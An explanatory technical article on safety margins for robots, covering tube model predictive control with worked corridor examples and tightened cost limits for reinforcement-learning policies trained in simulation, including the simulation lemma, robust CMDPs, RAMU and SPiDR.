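Suppose a robot on wheels that also roll sideways drives down a corridor and must stay within 1 m of the centre line. At each step, the command moves it $u$ metres sideways and a disturbance moves it up to 0.02 m either way:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad |w(k)| \le 0.02$$

Let the tracking controller correct a fifth of the error per step, so $K = -0.2$ and $A + BK = 0.8$. The margin $i$ steps ahead is

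$$m_i = 0.02\,(1 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.8^{\,i-1}) = 0.1\,(1 - 0.8^{\,i})$$

| Steps ahead | Margin without feedback (m) | Margin with feedback (m) | Limit for the planner with feedback (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.911 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Without feedback, the margin uses up half of the 1 m limit after 25 steps and all of it after 50, but with feedback it never exceeds 0.10 m. At an error of 0.10 m, the controller reduces the error by 0.02 m per step, exactly what the worst disturbance adds. For a contraction factor $\rho$ (here 0.8) and a one-step bound $\bar w$, the margin tends to $\bar w/(1-\rho)$. It grows quickly as $\rho$ approaches 1, and would be 0.20 m at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.40 m at $\rho = 0.95$.

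The error only reaches 0.10 m if the disturbance pushes the same way for many steps. If the disturbances were independent and spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02 m, the error's standard deviation would settle at 0.019 m, a fifth of the margin. Methods that tighten limits by probability, such as the sampling method of Kerz and colleagues, use this difference between typical and worst-case error. But a wrong friction value or an unmodelled slope pushes the same way at every step, and the robot then ends up 0.10 m off its plan.

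### The command range that feedback needs

At an error of 0.10 m, the correction is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 m per step. If the motors can move the robot sideways by at most 0.05 m per step, the planner can use only 0.03 m of that. The 0.02 m held in reserve equals the disturbance bound, because a robot holding its position against a steady push of 0.02 m per step has to push back by the same amount. If the motors could move the robot by less than 0.02 m per step, no choice of $K$ would keep it in the corridor.

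The robot that braked in front of a wall had no such reserve, because its plan used all of the simulated floor's grip. A command margin would limit planned braking to 3.9 m/s², the most that the slipperiest floor can supply, instead of the simulator's 5.9 m/s². The robot would then start braking at the same point as with a 10 cm margin on the distance.

A stronger correction makes the tube narrower. With $K = -1$ the controller removes the whole error at every step, and the corridor margin falls from 0.10 m to 0.02 m. But the controller also reacts to sensor noise. If position readings are off by up to 5 mm, changing $K$ from $-0.2$ to $-1$ cuts the margin from 0.105 m to 0.025 m but raises the command reserve from 0.022 m to 0.030 m. Real motors also respond late, so a strong correction can cause oscillation. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022)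 optimises the tightening in advance, and reports that in numerical examples this enlarged the region from which the controller can reach its target.

*A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (Lorenzetti and Pavone, 2019) covers linear systems whose state the robot has to estimate from noisy measurements. Its method uses a single tube of constant width, so the problem the robot solves while running is no more complex than in MPC without margins and with perfect measurements.

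Tightening the command limits affects how the robot moves. *Robust MPC for tracking of nonholonomic robots with additive disturbances* (2017) compared tube MPC with another robust controller on a simulated robot that cannot move sideways. The other controller applied its planned commands without feedback between updates. Tube MPC followed the reference more closely once it had settled, because its feedback kept acting between updates, but it did worse while catching up, because its command limits were tighter.

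### Growing and fixed margins

According to Sieber and colleagues, two versions of tube MPC are the most widely used. In *Systems with persistent disturbances* (Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa, 2001), the margin grows along the planning horizon, as in the table. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) uses the full width $\Omega$ at every step.

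With growing margins, every new plan starts from the robot's measured state, so the initial error is zero and so is the initial margin. The robot receives the first planned command with no correction added. The feedback gain $K$ is used only to calculate the later margins, which assume that the robot will be able to correct its errors later. In the corridor, the planner may use the full 0.05 m for its first command, 0.046 m for the second, and a little less for each one after that, approaching 0.03 m.

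With a fixed margin, the planner can choose any start for the nominal robot that keeps the real robot inside the tube around it. The real robot then applies the first planned command plus $K$ times its offset from the chosen start, as set out in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019). In the corridor, the nominal robot must stay within 0.90 m of the centre line, but the real robot may be at 1.00 m when the nominal robot is at 0.90 m. The planner can use only 0.03 m of command at every step, leaving 0.02 m for the correction.

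A fixed margin requires only one set, but $\Omega$ is a sum of infinitely many terms. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) gives the usual way around this. Engineers look for a number of steps $r$ after which the disturbance set has shrunk enough to fit inside a scaled-down copy of itself:

$$(A+BK)^r\,\mathcal{W} \subseteq \rho\,\mathcal{W}, \qquad \rho < 1$$

They then add up the first $r$ terms and divide the sum by $1-\rho$. The resulting set contains $\Omega$ and, like $\Omega$, keeps any error that starts inside it. In the corridor with $r = 10$, the scale factor $\rho$ is 0.107 and the first ten terms add up to 0.0893 m, which gives 0.10 m. With several state variables, the set is usually somewhat larger than $\Omega$, and a larger $r$ brings it closer to $\Omega$.

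Some tubes can also stretch or change shape along the plan. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) names several such families, which generally allow narrower margins but require more computation.

Choosing the contraction factor is a design decision, as a recent example shows. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, designed a growing tube for a simulated two-wheeled robot that balances upright. Without feedback any error in its tilt grows by itself, so margins from the model alone would soon be useless. They assumed that the motor voltage could be off by up to 0.075 V, about 3% of its 2.2 V limit. In one step of 10 ms, that changes the robot's tilt rate by up to 0.05 rad/s. Their tube consists of ellipsoids $e^\top P e \le \delta_i^2$ whose radius follows

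$$\delta_{i+1} = 0.815\,\delta_i + \delta_1$$

so that the tube approaches 5.4 times its width after one step.

The printed condition for $P$ and $K$, $(A+BK)^\top P (A+BK) \preceq 0.815\,P$, does not support this recursion, because it shrinks the squared radius by a factor of 0.815 and the radius itself only by $\sqrt{0.815} \approx 0.90$. At 0.90, the tube would approach 10.3 times its first width, nearly twice what it would reach at 0.815. This may be only a misprint, but confusing the two factors can easily make a tube too narrow. Simulations would rarely reveal the mistake, because random disturbances seldom push the error to the edge of the tube.

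### Why a plan exists at every step

A margin is little use if the planner can fail to find a plan halfway through a task. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, note that MPC without margins sometimes tolerates small disturbances, but that this tolerance can be arbitrarily small or absent when the state has hard limits. Tube MPC is designed so that if the planner can find a plan at one step, it can find one at the next, and therefore at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

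In the corridor with growing margins, the argument goes as follows. The planner has found states $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_N$ with $|z_i| \le 1 - m_i$. The robot carries out the first command, and a disturbance puts it at $z_1 + w$ instead of $z_1$. A new plan can follow the rest of the old one while the tracking controller removes the deviation, which shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step:

$$z'_i = z_{i+1} + 0.8^{\,i}\,w$$

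Step $i$ of the new plan corresponds to step $i+1$ of the old one, where the limit was $1 - m_{i+1}$. The deviation adds at most $0.02 \times 0.8^i$, which is exactly the difference between $m_{i+1}$ and $m_i$. Therefore

$$|z'_i| \;\le\; 1 - m_{i+1} + 0.02 \times 0.8^{\,i} \;=\; 1 - m_i$$

and the new plan meets its limits. Each increase in the margin along the horizon leaves room for one disturbance that has not happened yet. The same calculation works for the commands. The planner may well find a better plan, but it only needs one to exist.

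The old plan ended at step $N$, so the new one is a step short. To fill the gap, tube MPC requires every plan to end in a terminal set, a region from which the tracking controller alone can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely. In the corridor, the controller corrects a fifth of the robot's distance from the centre line, which is at most 0.05 m as long as the robot is within 0.25 m of the line. The robot also stays in that region, because from 0.25 m it moves to at most 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.22 m. To leave room for the errors that build up along the way, the plan's last state must be within $0.25 - m_N$ of the centre line, which is 0.16 m for a ten-step plan.

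Every plan has to reach the terminal set, so the horizon limits how far from the centre line the robot can start. Without margins, an $N$-step plan exists for any start within $0.25 + 0.05N$ metres of the line, up to the 1 m limit. With margins, that distance falls to $0.25 + 0.03N$ metres. Covering the whole width then takes a horizon of 25 steps instead of 15, so the robot has to solve a larger problem at every step.

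The argument is shorter with a fixed margin. The nominal robot can keep following its old plan, because the real robot's error was at most 0.10 m before the disturbance and is at most 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.10 m after it. The terminal set only has to contain the nominal robot, which has no disturbances.

The guarantee holds only if every disturbance stays within $\mathcal{W}$. A single disturbance outside it can push the robot to a state from which no feasible plan exists. As Kerz and colleagues point out, if disturbances have no upper limit, recursive feasibility can hold only with some probability. But if $\mathcal{W}$ is very large, the tightened problem may have a small feasible region or none. *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (2023) tried four tube sizes between 0.05 and 0.3 for its tube MPC baseline and kept the best, because using the true disturbance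 bound could have left the problem without a solution. The guarantee no longer applies to that baseline, since its tube was chosen for performance.

Another common remedy is to soften the limits. Fici and colleagues allow the planned state to exceed its tightened limits at a heavy penalty, so these limits can never make the planning problem unsolvable. This is sensible for a balancing robot, which would fall over if it stopped receiving commands. But finding a plan then no longer shows that the limits hold, so someone has to check how often the plans exceeded the tightened limits.

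### Tubes for nonlinear robots

The derivation relied on subtracting two linear equations. Most robots are nonlinear. For example, the torque needed to hold an arm depends on its posture, and a tyre's sideways force levels off as it begins to slide. For such robots, the planned command no longer cancels out in the subtraction, and the error develops differently from one part of the plan to another.

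The simplest approach is to use a linear approximation and count its error as part of the disturbance. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) does this for cars and assumes that a sufficiently large disturbance margin covers the extra error. The assumption needs checking because the approximation gets worse as the car moves away from the state around which it was computed. The linear model may be least accurate when the car swerves to avoid an obstacle.

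Propagating the error bound with the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which an error can grow in one step, requires no linear approximation. With the corridor's one-step error of 0.02 m and $L = 1.05$, the margin reaches 0.95 m after 25 steps, nearly all of the 1 m limit. Köhler and colleagues describe such methods as simple to apply but very conservative for long horizons.

Adding a tracking controller doesn't always bring $L$ below 1. A robot that is 10 cm off its path but moving at the right speed must first build up some speed towards the path to get back. After one short step, its position error is still almost 10 cm and it now has a speed error as well. The ordinary distance between the robot's state and its plan has therefore grown, which looks like divergence even though the robot is recovering.

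Köhler and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance differently. They assume an incremental Lyapunov function $V_\delta(x, z)$, which measures the difference between two states, and a tracking controller that multiplies the function's square root by at most $\rho < 1$ at every step. For many robots, the function can be a weighted sum of the squared position error, the squared speed error and the product of the two errors. An error that the robot is already correcting then counts for less than one that is still growing. A system for which such a function and controller exist is called incrementally stabilisable. One way to find them is to use contraction metrics, which measure how quickly neighbouring trajectories approach each other.

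With this measure, the nonlinear case looks much like the corridor. If a limit has the form $g_j(x,u) \le 0$, the planner must satisfy

$$g_j(z_k, v_k) + c_j\,\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}\,\bar w \;\le\; 0$$

Here $\bar w$ is the one-step disturbance bound in the new measure, and $c_j$ is the most that the limit's value can change per unit of that measure. Setting $c_j = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\bar w = 0.02$ gives the margins in the table. Using ordinary distance, no feedback and $L$ in place of $\rho$ gives the Lipschitz margins, which Köhler and colleagues identify as a special case of their method. If $\rho$ is below 1, the margin never exceeds $c_j \bar w/(1-\rho)$, however long the horizon.

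The proof of recursive feasibility also has the same structure. The new plan follows the old one while the tracking controller removes the deviation, and the growing margin leaves room for that deviation. If the disturbance bound is constant, engineers can calculate all margins beforehand, so the online problem has the same complexity as MPC without margins. They need only the numbers $\rho$, $c_j$ and $\bar w$ and a few bounds, not an explicit formula for $V_\delta$.

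One drawback is that the method describes the tube by a single number. It assumes that the whole disturbance acts in the worst direction for each limit, and that every part of the error shrinks as slowly as the slowest. For linear systems, this gives larger margins than adding up the sets of possible errors from each step. The contraction also holds only while the real and nominal states are close enough, so the tube has to fit inside that region. Finally, the proof guarantees only that the robot settles near its target, because disturbances keep moving it.

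Fixed margins work the same way for nonlinear systems. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) describes a version in which the planner chooses the nominal starting state from a constant-width tube defined by an incremental Lyapunov function. Köhler and colleagues also let the disturbance bound change with the state and command, so the tubes widen and narrow along the plan.

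### Use on a robot arm and on racing cars

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) used the nonlinear method with growing margins on a KUKA LBR4+ robot arm. According to the paper, this was the first experiment with a nonlinear tracking MPC whose safety properties were guaranteed by design. The arm's hand had to follow a target set by a user while avoiding obstacles and the robot's own body. The joints had to stay within their angle limits and not exceed 2.3 rad/s in speed or 8 rad/s² in acceleration.

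The nominal model was simple because only the first four joints affect the position of the hand and existing low-level controllers compensated for the arm's weight and inertia. It assumed that each joint would accelerate exactly as commanded, and the researchers treated any error left by the low-level controllers as the disturbance. To measure it, they ran the arm along sample trajectories and compared its state with the nominal prediction at every planning step of 0.4 s. The largest error in any state variable was 0.06, and they designed the tube for errors of up to 0.1.

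The state contains both joint angles and joint speeds, so this figure mixes radians and radians per second. If the 0.06 were an angle error at the shoulder, it would move the hand of the outstretched arm, which is almost a metre long, by about 6 cm in one step. The extra two thirds was a precaution without a coverage probability. The recorded errors were larger for larger accelerations, so a constant bound that covered the fastest movements was wider than necessary for slow ones.

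The robot recomputed its plan every 0.4 s, while the tracking controller ran at 1 kHz. Between two plans, a joint at its speed limit can turn by 53°, so keeping the arm inside the tube depended mostly on the tracking controller. The planner also chose its own resting point, as close to the user's target as possible while staying at least the full tube width, $\bar w/(1-\rho)$, from every limit. If the arm could not safely reach the target, it stopped short, and the planner still had a valid plan.

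In thousands of runs with different starts and targets, the arm never came close to an obstacle. Nubert and colleagues attribute this to the bound on the model error and describe the operation as safe but conservative. The margin was probably larger than necessary. The experiment does not show how much of the safety came from the margin, because the researchers also replaced the obstacles with larger, smooth shapes, which added clearance, and they report no comparison with a controller without margins.

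The slow planner was a more obvious weakness. The arm took 0.4 to 0.8 s to respond to a new target and lagged behind moving targets. Nubert and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the planner, using about 50 million examples computed in advance. The network computed each command in about 1 ms, 200 times faster than the planner, and updated the command every 40 ms.

The network's imitation errors are another source of disturbance, and the researchers gave them part of the same budget:

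$$\bar w = \bar w_{\text{model}} + \bar w_{\text{network}}$$

The planner's guarantees carry over if the distance between where the network's command moves the arm and where the planner's command would have moved it never exceeds the network's share of the allowed error. In simulation, about 90% of sampled points met this condition. A run passes through many points, so this is well short of a guarantee for whole runs, as the researchers acknowledge.

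On the real arm the network caused no failures, but the commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limit. Nubert and colleagues attribute this to a large feedback gain combined with measurement noise, which their design did not account for. They suggest including the noise in the design or using a gentler tracking controller. The same effect occurs in the corridor, where a stronger correction reduces the position margin but needs a larger command reserve when the sensors are noisy.

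A disturbance bound is harder to choose for racing cars because the model error depends on the car's speed. Wischnewski and colleagues developed tube MPC for such cars in *A Tube-MPC Approach to Autonomous Multi-Vehicle Racing on High-Speed Ovals*. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes how a team reached new speeds with a full-size autonomous car before and during a race at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway in October 2021. The simulator's tyre data came from warm conditions, which made the car's limits hard to predict, so the team raised the speed on the track in small steps. In one attempt, the software could not prevent a loss of control, and the car had an incident.

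Taking a bend 10% faster requires 21% more sideways force from the tyres, and close to the limit of grip the model error can rise much faster than that force. A disturbance set measured at one speed is therefore a poor guide to the errors at the next. The tube for the first lap at a higher speed has to be extrapolated from slower laps, because the data needed to set its width can only be collected by driving that lap.

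## How is the cost limit tightened when a policy is trained in simulation?

Tube MPC applies its margins in a planner that runs on the robot. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such planner, so the margin has to be applied during training. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the margin has to cover the extra cost that the policy can incur on the real robot compared with simulation.

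### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

Each time step has a cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 gives later steps less weight, so the total cost cannot exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the maximum is 100, so a cost limit of 25 lets the robot spend about a quarter of its time in states that cost 1.

For each state and command, the simulator and the real robot each have a probability distribution over next states. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If this distance never exceeds $\varepsilon$, one can pair simulated and real steps from the same state and command so that they end in different states with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

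To bound the difference in cost, imagine runs that follow the simulator for the first $t$ steps and the real dynamics after that. With $t = 0$ the whole run is real, and as $t$ grows it becomes wholly simulated. Delaying the switch by one step changes a single transition. Both runs then continue under the real dynamics and differ only in the state they continue from. The expected future cost from any state lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes it by at most $\varepsilon$ times that maximum. Adding up these differences, with their discounts, gives

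$$C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{sim}} \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \;=\; \frac{\gamma\, c_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the simulation lemma. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because an error can happen at any of the roughly 100 steps that count. The other appears because a single error can put the robot in a state where it incurs the maximum cost at each of the next 100 steps.

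With the limit of 25, an error of 0.001 requires a margin of 9.9, so the policy must meet a limit of 15.1 in simulation. An error of 0.0025 means one wrong step in 400, or one every 8 seconds at 50 steps per second. This error requires a margin of 24.75, which leaves a simulated limit of 0.25. An error of 0.01 would require a margin of 99, which no policy can provide.

The lemma overstates large errors, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, because it lets the simulator misplace probability at every step until more than all of it is wrong. They track how much probability the simulated and real distributions still share, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. In the notation used here, their bound on the gap is

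$$c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

| Error per step $\varepsilon$ | Margin from the standard lemma | Limit left in simulation | Margin from the tight bound | Limit left in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.0025 | 24.75 | 0.25 | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | none | 49.7 | none |

The tight margin cannot be reduced without knowing more about the robot, because for some robots the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by the full margin. Suppose the simulated robot never falls, while the real one falls with probability 0.001 at every step, stays down, and costs 1 per step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the simulator predicts a total of 0, but the real expected total is 9.0. Longer tasks need a larger margin. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the largest possible total is 1,000, and the same error of 0.001 requires a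 margin of 500 even under the tight bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the way simulators learn, because better analysis of the gap can help little.

### Errors measured as distances

Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two states are. If a deterministic simulator predicts that a robot will be at 1.500 m and the real robot, also deterministic, ends up at 1.501 m, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Robot simulators are slightly wrong at almost every step, so the bound above is useless for most robots.

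As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance $D_W$ instead. It is the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, using the cheapest moves. In the example it is 1 mm. Their bound for a policy $\pi$ trained with domain randomization is

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[\, C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\xi}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^\star)(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

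Here $p^\star$ is the real dynamics, $\hat p_\xi$ the simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $d_\xi$ the distribution of states and commands that the policy visits in that simulator. $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. The derivation is the same as before, with $L_C D_W$ replacing $\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose moving a robot 10 cm closer to an obstacle adds at most 1 to its expected total cost, so $L_C$ is 10 per metre. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the margin for a simulator that is off by 1 mm at every step is 99 × 10 × 0.001, or about 1.

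Nobody knows $L_C$ for a real robot, and it may not exist because the cost can jump. The Go1's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint passes 75% of its angle limit, and the expected total cost jumps with it, however small the movement. The race car's cost also jumps at the edge of an obstacle. Strictly speaking, the bound therefore covers neither of the hardware tasks on which As and colleagues tested their method. A designer could fix this by replacing the jump with a steep ramp that starts before the limit.

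The bound also differs from the simulation lemma by averaging the error over the states the policy visits, so training can reduce the margin by keeping the policy where the simulator is accurate.

### Subtracting a constant from the limit

The simplest way to tighten the limit is to replace $d$ with $d - m$ and leave the rest of training unchanged. Since the discounted weights of all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, this has the same effect as keeping $d$ and adding $(1-\gamma)m$ to the cost of every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a margin of 9.9 adds 0.099 per step, whether the robot is on an open floor or beside an obstacle. The policy cannot reduce this added cost by going somewhere else, so it has to cut its ordinary costs, even where the simulator is accurate.

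As and colleagues trained policies for their race car in simulation with the cost limit tightened to 7.5 and to 0. The tighter limits lowered the cost on the real car, but both policies still broke the real limit. With a limit of 0, training did not converge to a policy that met the limit. Common algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) often fail with zero limits, so that run is better evidence about the algorithm than about the margin. The experiment does not show whether a limit between 0 and 7.5 would have worked.

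Tightened cost limits were already used against a different kind of error. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considers a program that learns in the real environment and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The numbers of states and commands are finite. Earlier methods of this kind exceeded the limit by a total that grew with the square root of the number of episodes.

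One of their algorithms adds an allowance to each estimated cost, proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits to that state and command, so that rarely tried commands look expensive. It starts from a policy that is known to be strictly safe and uses only that until the estimates are good enough. With high probability, the expected cost never exceeds the limit in any episode. Their other algorithm needs only the knowledge that a strictly safe policy exists, and what it would cost. It requires

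$$C(\pi) + \epsilon_k \le d$$

in episode $k$, where the margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The total violation then stays below a fixed amount, however long the program runs.

The theoretical margins are very large. For a problem with 10 states, 4 commands, 10 steps per episode and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the formula for $\epsilon_k$ gives about 170 after a million episodes, although no episode can cost more than 10. The algorithm can still run because it weighs cost against reward with a multiplier and doesn't need the tightened problem to have a solution.

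These margins shrink because the program keeps collecting data from the environment where it must be safe, but running a simulator for longer does not change the difference between the simulator and the robot.

### Worst-case and risk-averse estimates of cost

A robust CMDP leaves the limit alone and changes the estimate of cost that has to meet it. The policy must satisfy

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi) \le d$$

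where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of plausible dynamics. The margin is the difference between the worst cost in this set and the cost in the nominal simulator, so it changes with every policy.

Computing the worst case is the hard part. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), an early attempt on simulated robots, relies on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst dynamics may be different at every state and command. This lets a program compute the worst case one step at a time, but it also allows unrealistic dynamics, such as a floor that is slippery whenever the robot brakes and grips well whenever it accelerates towards a wall. The estimated worst-case cost is therefore too high.

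*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) applies the worst case to the reward as well as the cost. But the dynamics that are worst for the reward may not be worst for the cost. For example, a weak motor makes a delivery robot late, while a slippery floor makes it hit things. Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, shows that this causes a problem for ordinary CMDP algorithms, which often combine reward and cost into one score using a multiplier to weight the cost. When the two have different worst-case models, strong duality, the mathematical property that justifies the multiplier, does not hold. Ganguly's method uses no multiplier. It reduces the worst-case cost while the policy breaks the limit, and otherwise increases the worst-case reward.

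A milder approach gives bad outcomes extra weight without going all the way to the worst. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call theirs RAMU. It trains in a single simulator. For each recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it produces several alternative next states by stretching or shrinking the movement in each coordinate at random:

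$$\tilde s' = s + (s' - s)(1 + x), \qquad x \text{ between } -0.2 \text{ and } 0.2$$

The program estimates the future cost of each alternative, sorts the estimates from highest to lowest, and takes a weighted average that favours the high ones. With five alternatives and the weighting used in the experiments, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the estimates are 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, the ordinary average is 7.0 and the weighted average is 8.3, so the margin for that step is 1.3. Queeney and Benosman prove that using this weighted average is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of the alternatives within a certain set, so the program does not have to search for worst cases.

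RAMU was tested on five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a quadruped, in versions with altered physical parameters. Policies from standard constrained training met the cost limit in 51% of cases. RAMU's policies met it in 80% and earned 8% more reward on average. An ordinary average over the five alternatives already reached 74%, so most of the gain came from the perturbations. Domain randomization reached 76% when it varied the parameter that differed in the tests, but only 55% when it varied another one. A method that trains against an adversary, which sometimes replaces the robot's command with a harmful one, reached 82%.

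RAMU's perturbations only scale movements that the simulator already predicts. If the simulated car never slides sideways, none of the alternatives does either.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) moves the pessimism to deployment. Its method learns the whole distribution of future cost, then evaluates commands at run time using only the upper part of that distribution. The robot stays within the real cost limit if the resulting reduction in cost is at least a Lipschitz constant times the remaining sim-to-real error, the same condition as in the Wasserstein bound.

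### SPiDR's penalty for doubtful states

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the cost at each step and makes it larger where the simulator is less reliable. The Wasserstein bound shows how large it has to be. If every step costs

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L_C \max_{\xi} D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^\star)(s,a)$$

the penalties add up to at least the possible gap. The penalty printed in the paper is larger by a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, apparently because a per-step average has taken the place of a total in the derivation. The slip errs on the safe side and makes no difference in practice, because the method replaces the whole term with an estimate.

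The estimate is necessary because $D_W$ compares the simulators with the real robot, which the training program never sees. SPiDR uses the spread among the simulators themselves. Training starts from ordinary domain randomization. At every step, the program also gives each simulated robot's current state and command to $n$ further simulators with other random parameters and lets each compute one step. It then adds up the variances of the predicted next states over all components of the state:

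$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j})$$

The program records $c + \lambda v$ as the cost of the step, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, and the simulated robot continues in its own simulator. Any CMDP algorithm can then train the policy with the original limit $d$.

For the wheeled robot at the wall, suppose the simulators draw the friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8. If the robot brakes as hard as it can, they predict that it will slow by 0.08 to 0.16 m/s in one 0.02 s step, a variance of about 0.0005. If it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², every simulated floor has enough grip, so the predictions are identical. With $\lambda = 2{,}000$, each step of hard braking adds about 1 to the cost, and each step of gentle braking adds nothing. The policy learns to brake early and gently, much as it would under the command margin of tube MPC. In a simulated cart-pole task, As and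 colleagues similarly found that the spread of the predictions grew with the size of the command. It was largest near the upright position, where small differences have large effects.

One weakness of this estimate is that it adds variances in different units, so a spread of 0.1 rad/s in a joint's speed counts as much as one of 0.1 m in position. Variance is also a squared distance, whereas the bound needs a distance. As a result, when the spread halves, the penalty falls to a quarter instead of halving.

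### Choosing the weight λ

The central theorem of As and colleagues is that if the penalty at every state and command is at least as large as the true one, any policy that meets the limit in the penalised problem also meets it on the real robot. This follows because the real total cost is at most the simulated total plus the true penalties. That sum is at most the penalised total, which is at most the limit $d$. The theorem applies however the policy was trained, but only if the penalty is large enough at every state and command.

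Whether $\lambda v$ satisfies that condition is a separate matter. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distance $D_W$ between any of the simulators and the real robot is at most

$$k_1\, v(s,a) + k_2\,\varepsilon + r_n$$

where $\varepsilon$ now bounds how far the real dynamics are from the average of all the simulators, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factors $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants, and the remainder $r_n$ shrinks as the ensemble grows. The proof also assumes that the simulated next states always have some spread, which rules out a case like gentle braking, where all predictions coincide. The remainder is larger when there are more states, so the proof suits problems with finitely many states better than robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

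Nobody can compute these constants for a robot, so As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by experiment. They record the typical size of $v$ during training and pick a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They train policies for several weights in that range, test the one with the largest weight on the real robot first, and then lower the weight until the real cost closely matches the limit. If the largest weight is large enough, the first run on the robot is already safe, and the later runs recover performance.

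The race car experiments compared penalty weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65 with no penalty. With a weight of 45, the policy met the cost limit and still drove well. In a simulated cart-pole task, a weight of 0.6 kept the policy within the limit for every range of motor strength tested, but reduced the reward somewhat. These two weights differ by a factor of 75, so a weight that works for one robot doesn't indicate what will work for another.

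Lowering the weight until the measured real cost just meets the limit leaves no margin for measurement error. That cost is an average over a handful of runs, so a weight that passes may have passed by luck. Stopping at the previous, higher weight would be safer.

### Tests on a race car and a quadruped

The car drove to a goal past three obstacles, and the Go1 followed changing commands for its walking speed and turning rate. In the trials described earlier, the standard training method, ordinary domain randomization, broke the cost limit on both robots, while SPiDR met it.

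SPiDR did not lose reward on the car, because its slower policies stopped at the goal instead of overshooting it. On the Go1 quadruped, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. SPiDR also met the Go1's cost limit when the researchers switched to another common learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), whereas domain randomization with PPO met the limit only in simulation.

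On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of the trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. This is weak evidence against risk-averse estimates in general, because the comparison used RAMU with its default settings and, as its design prescribes, a single training simulator. As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomization was the main cause of RAMU's poor result, and note that the two methods could be combined. In four simulated benchmark tasks, where the test versions differed from training only in parameters such as friction and motor strength, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well.

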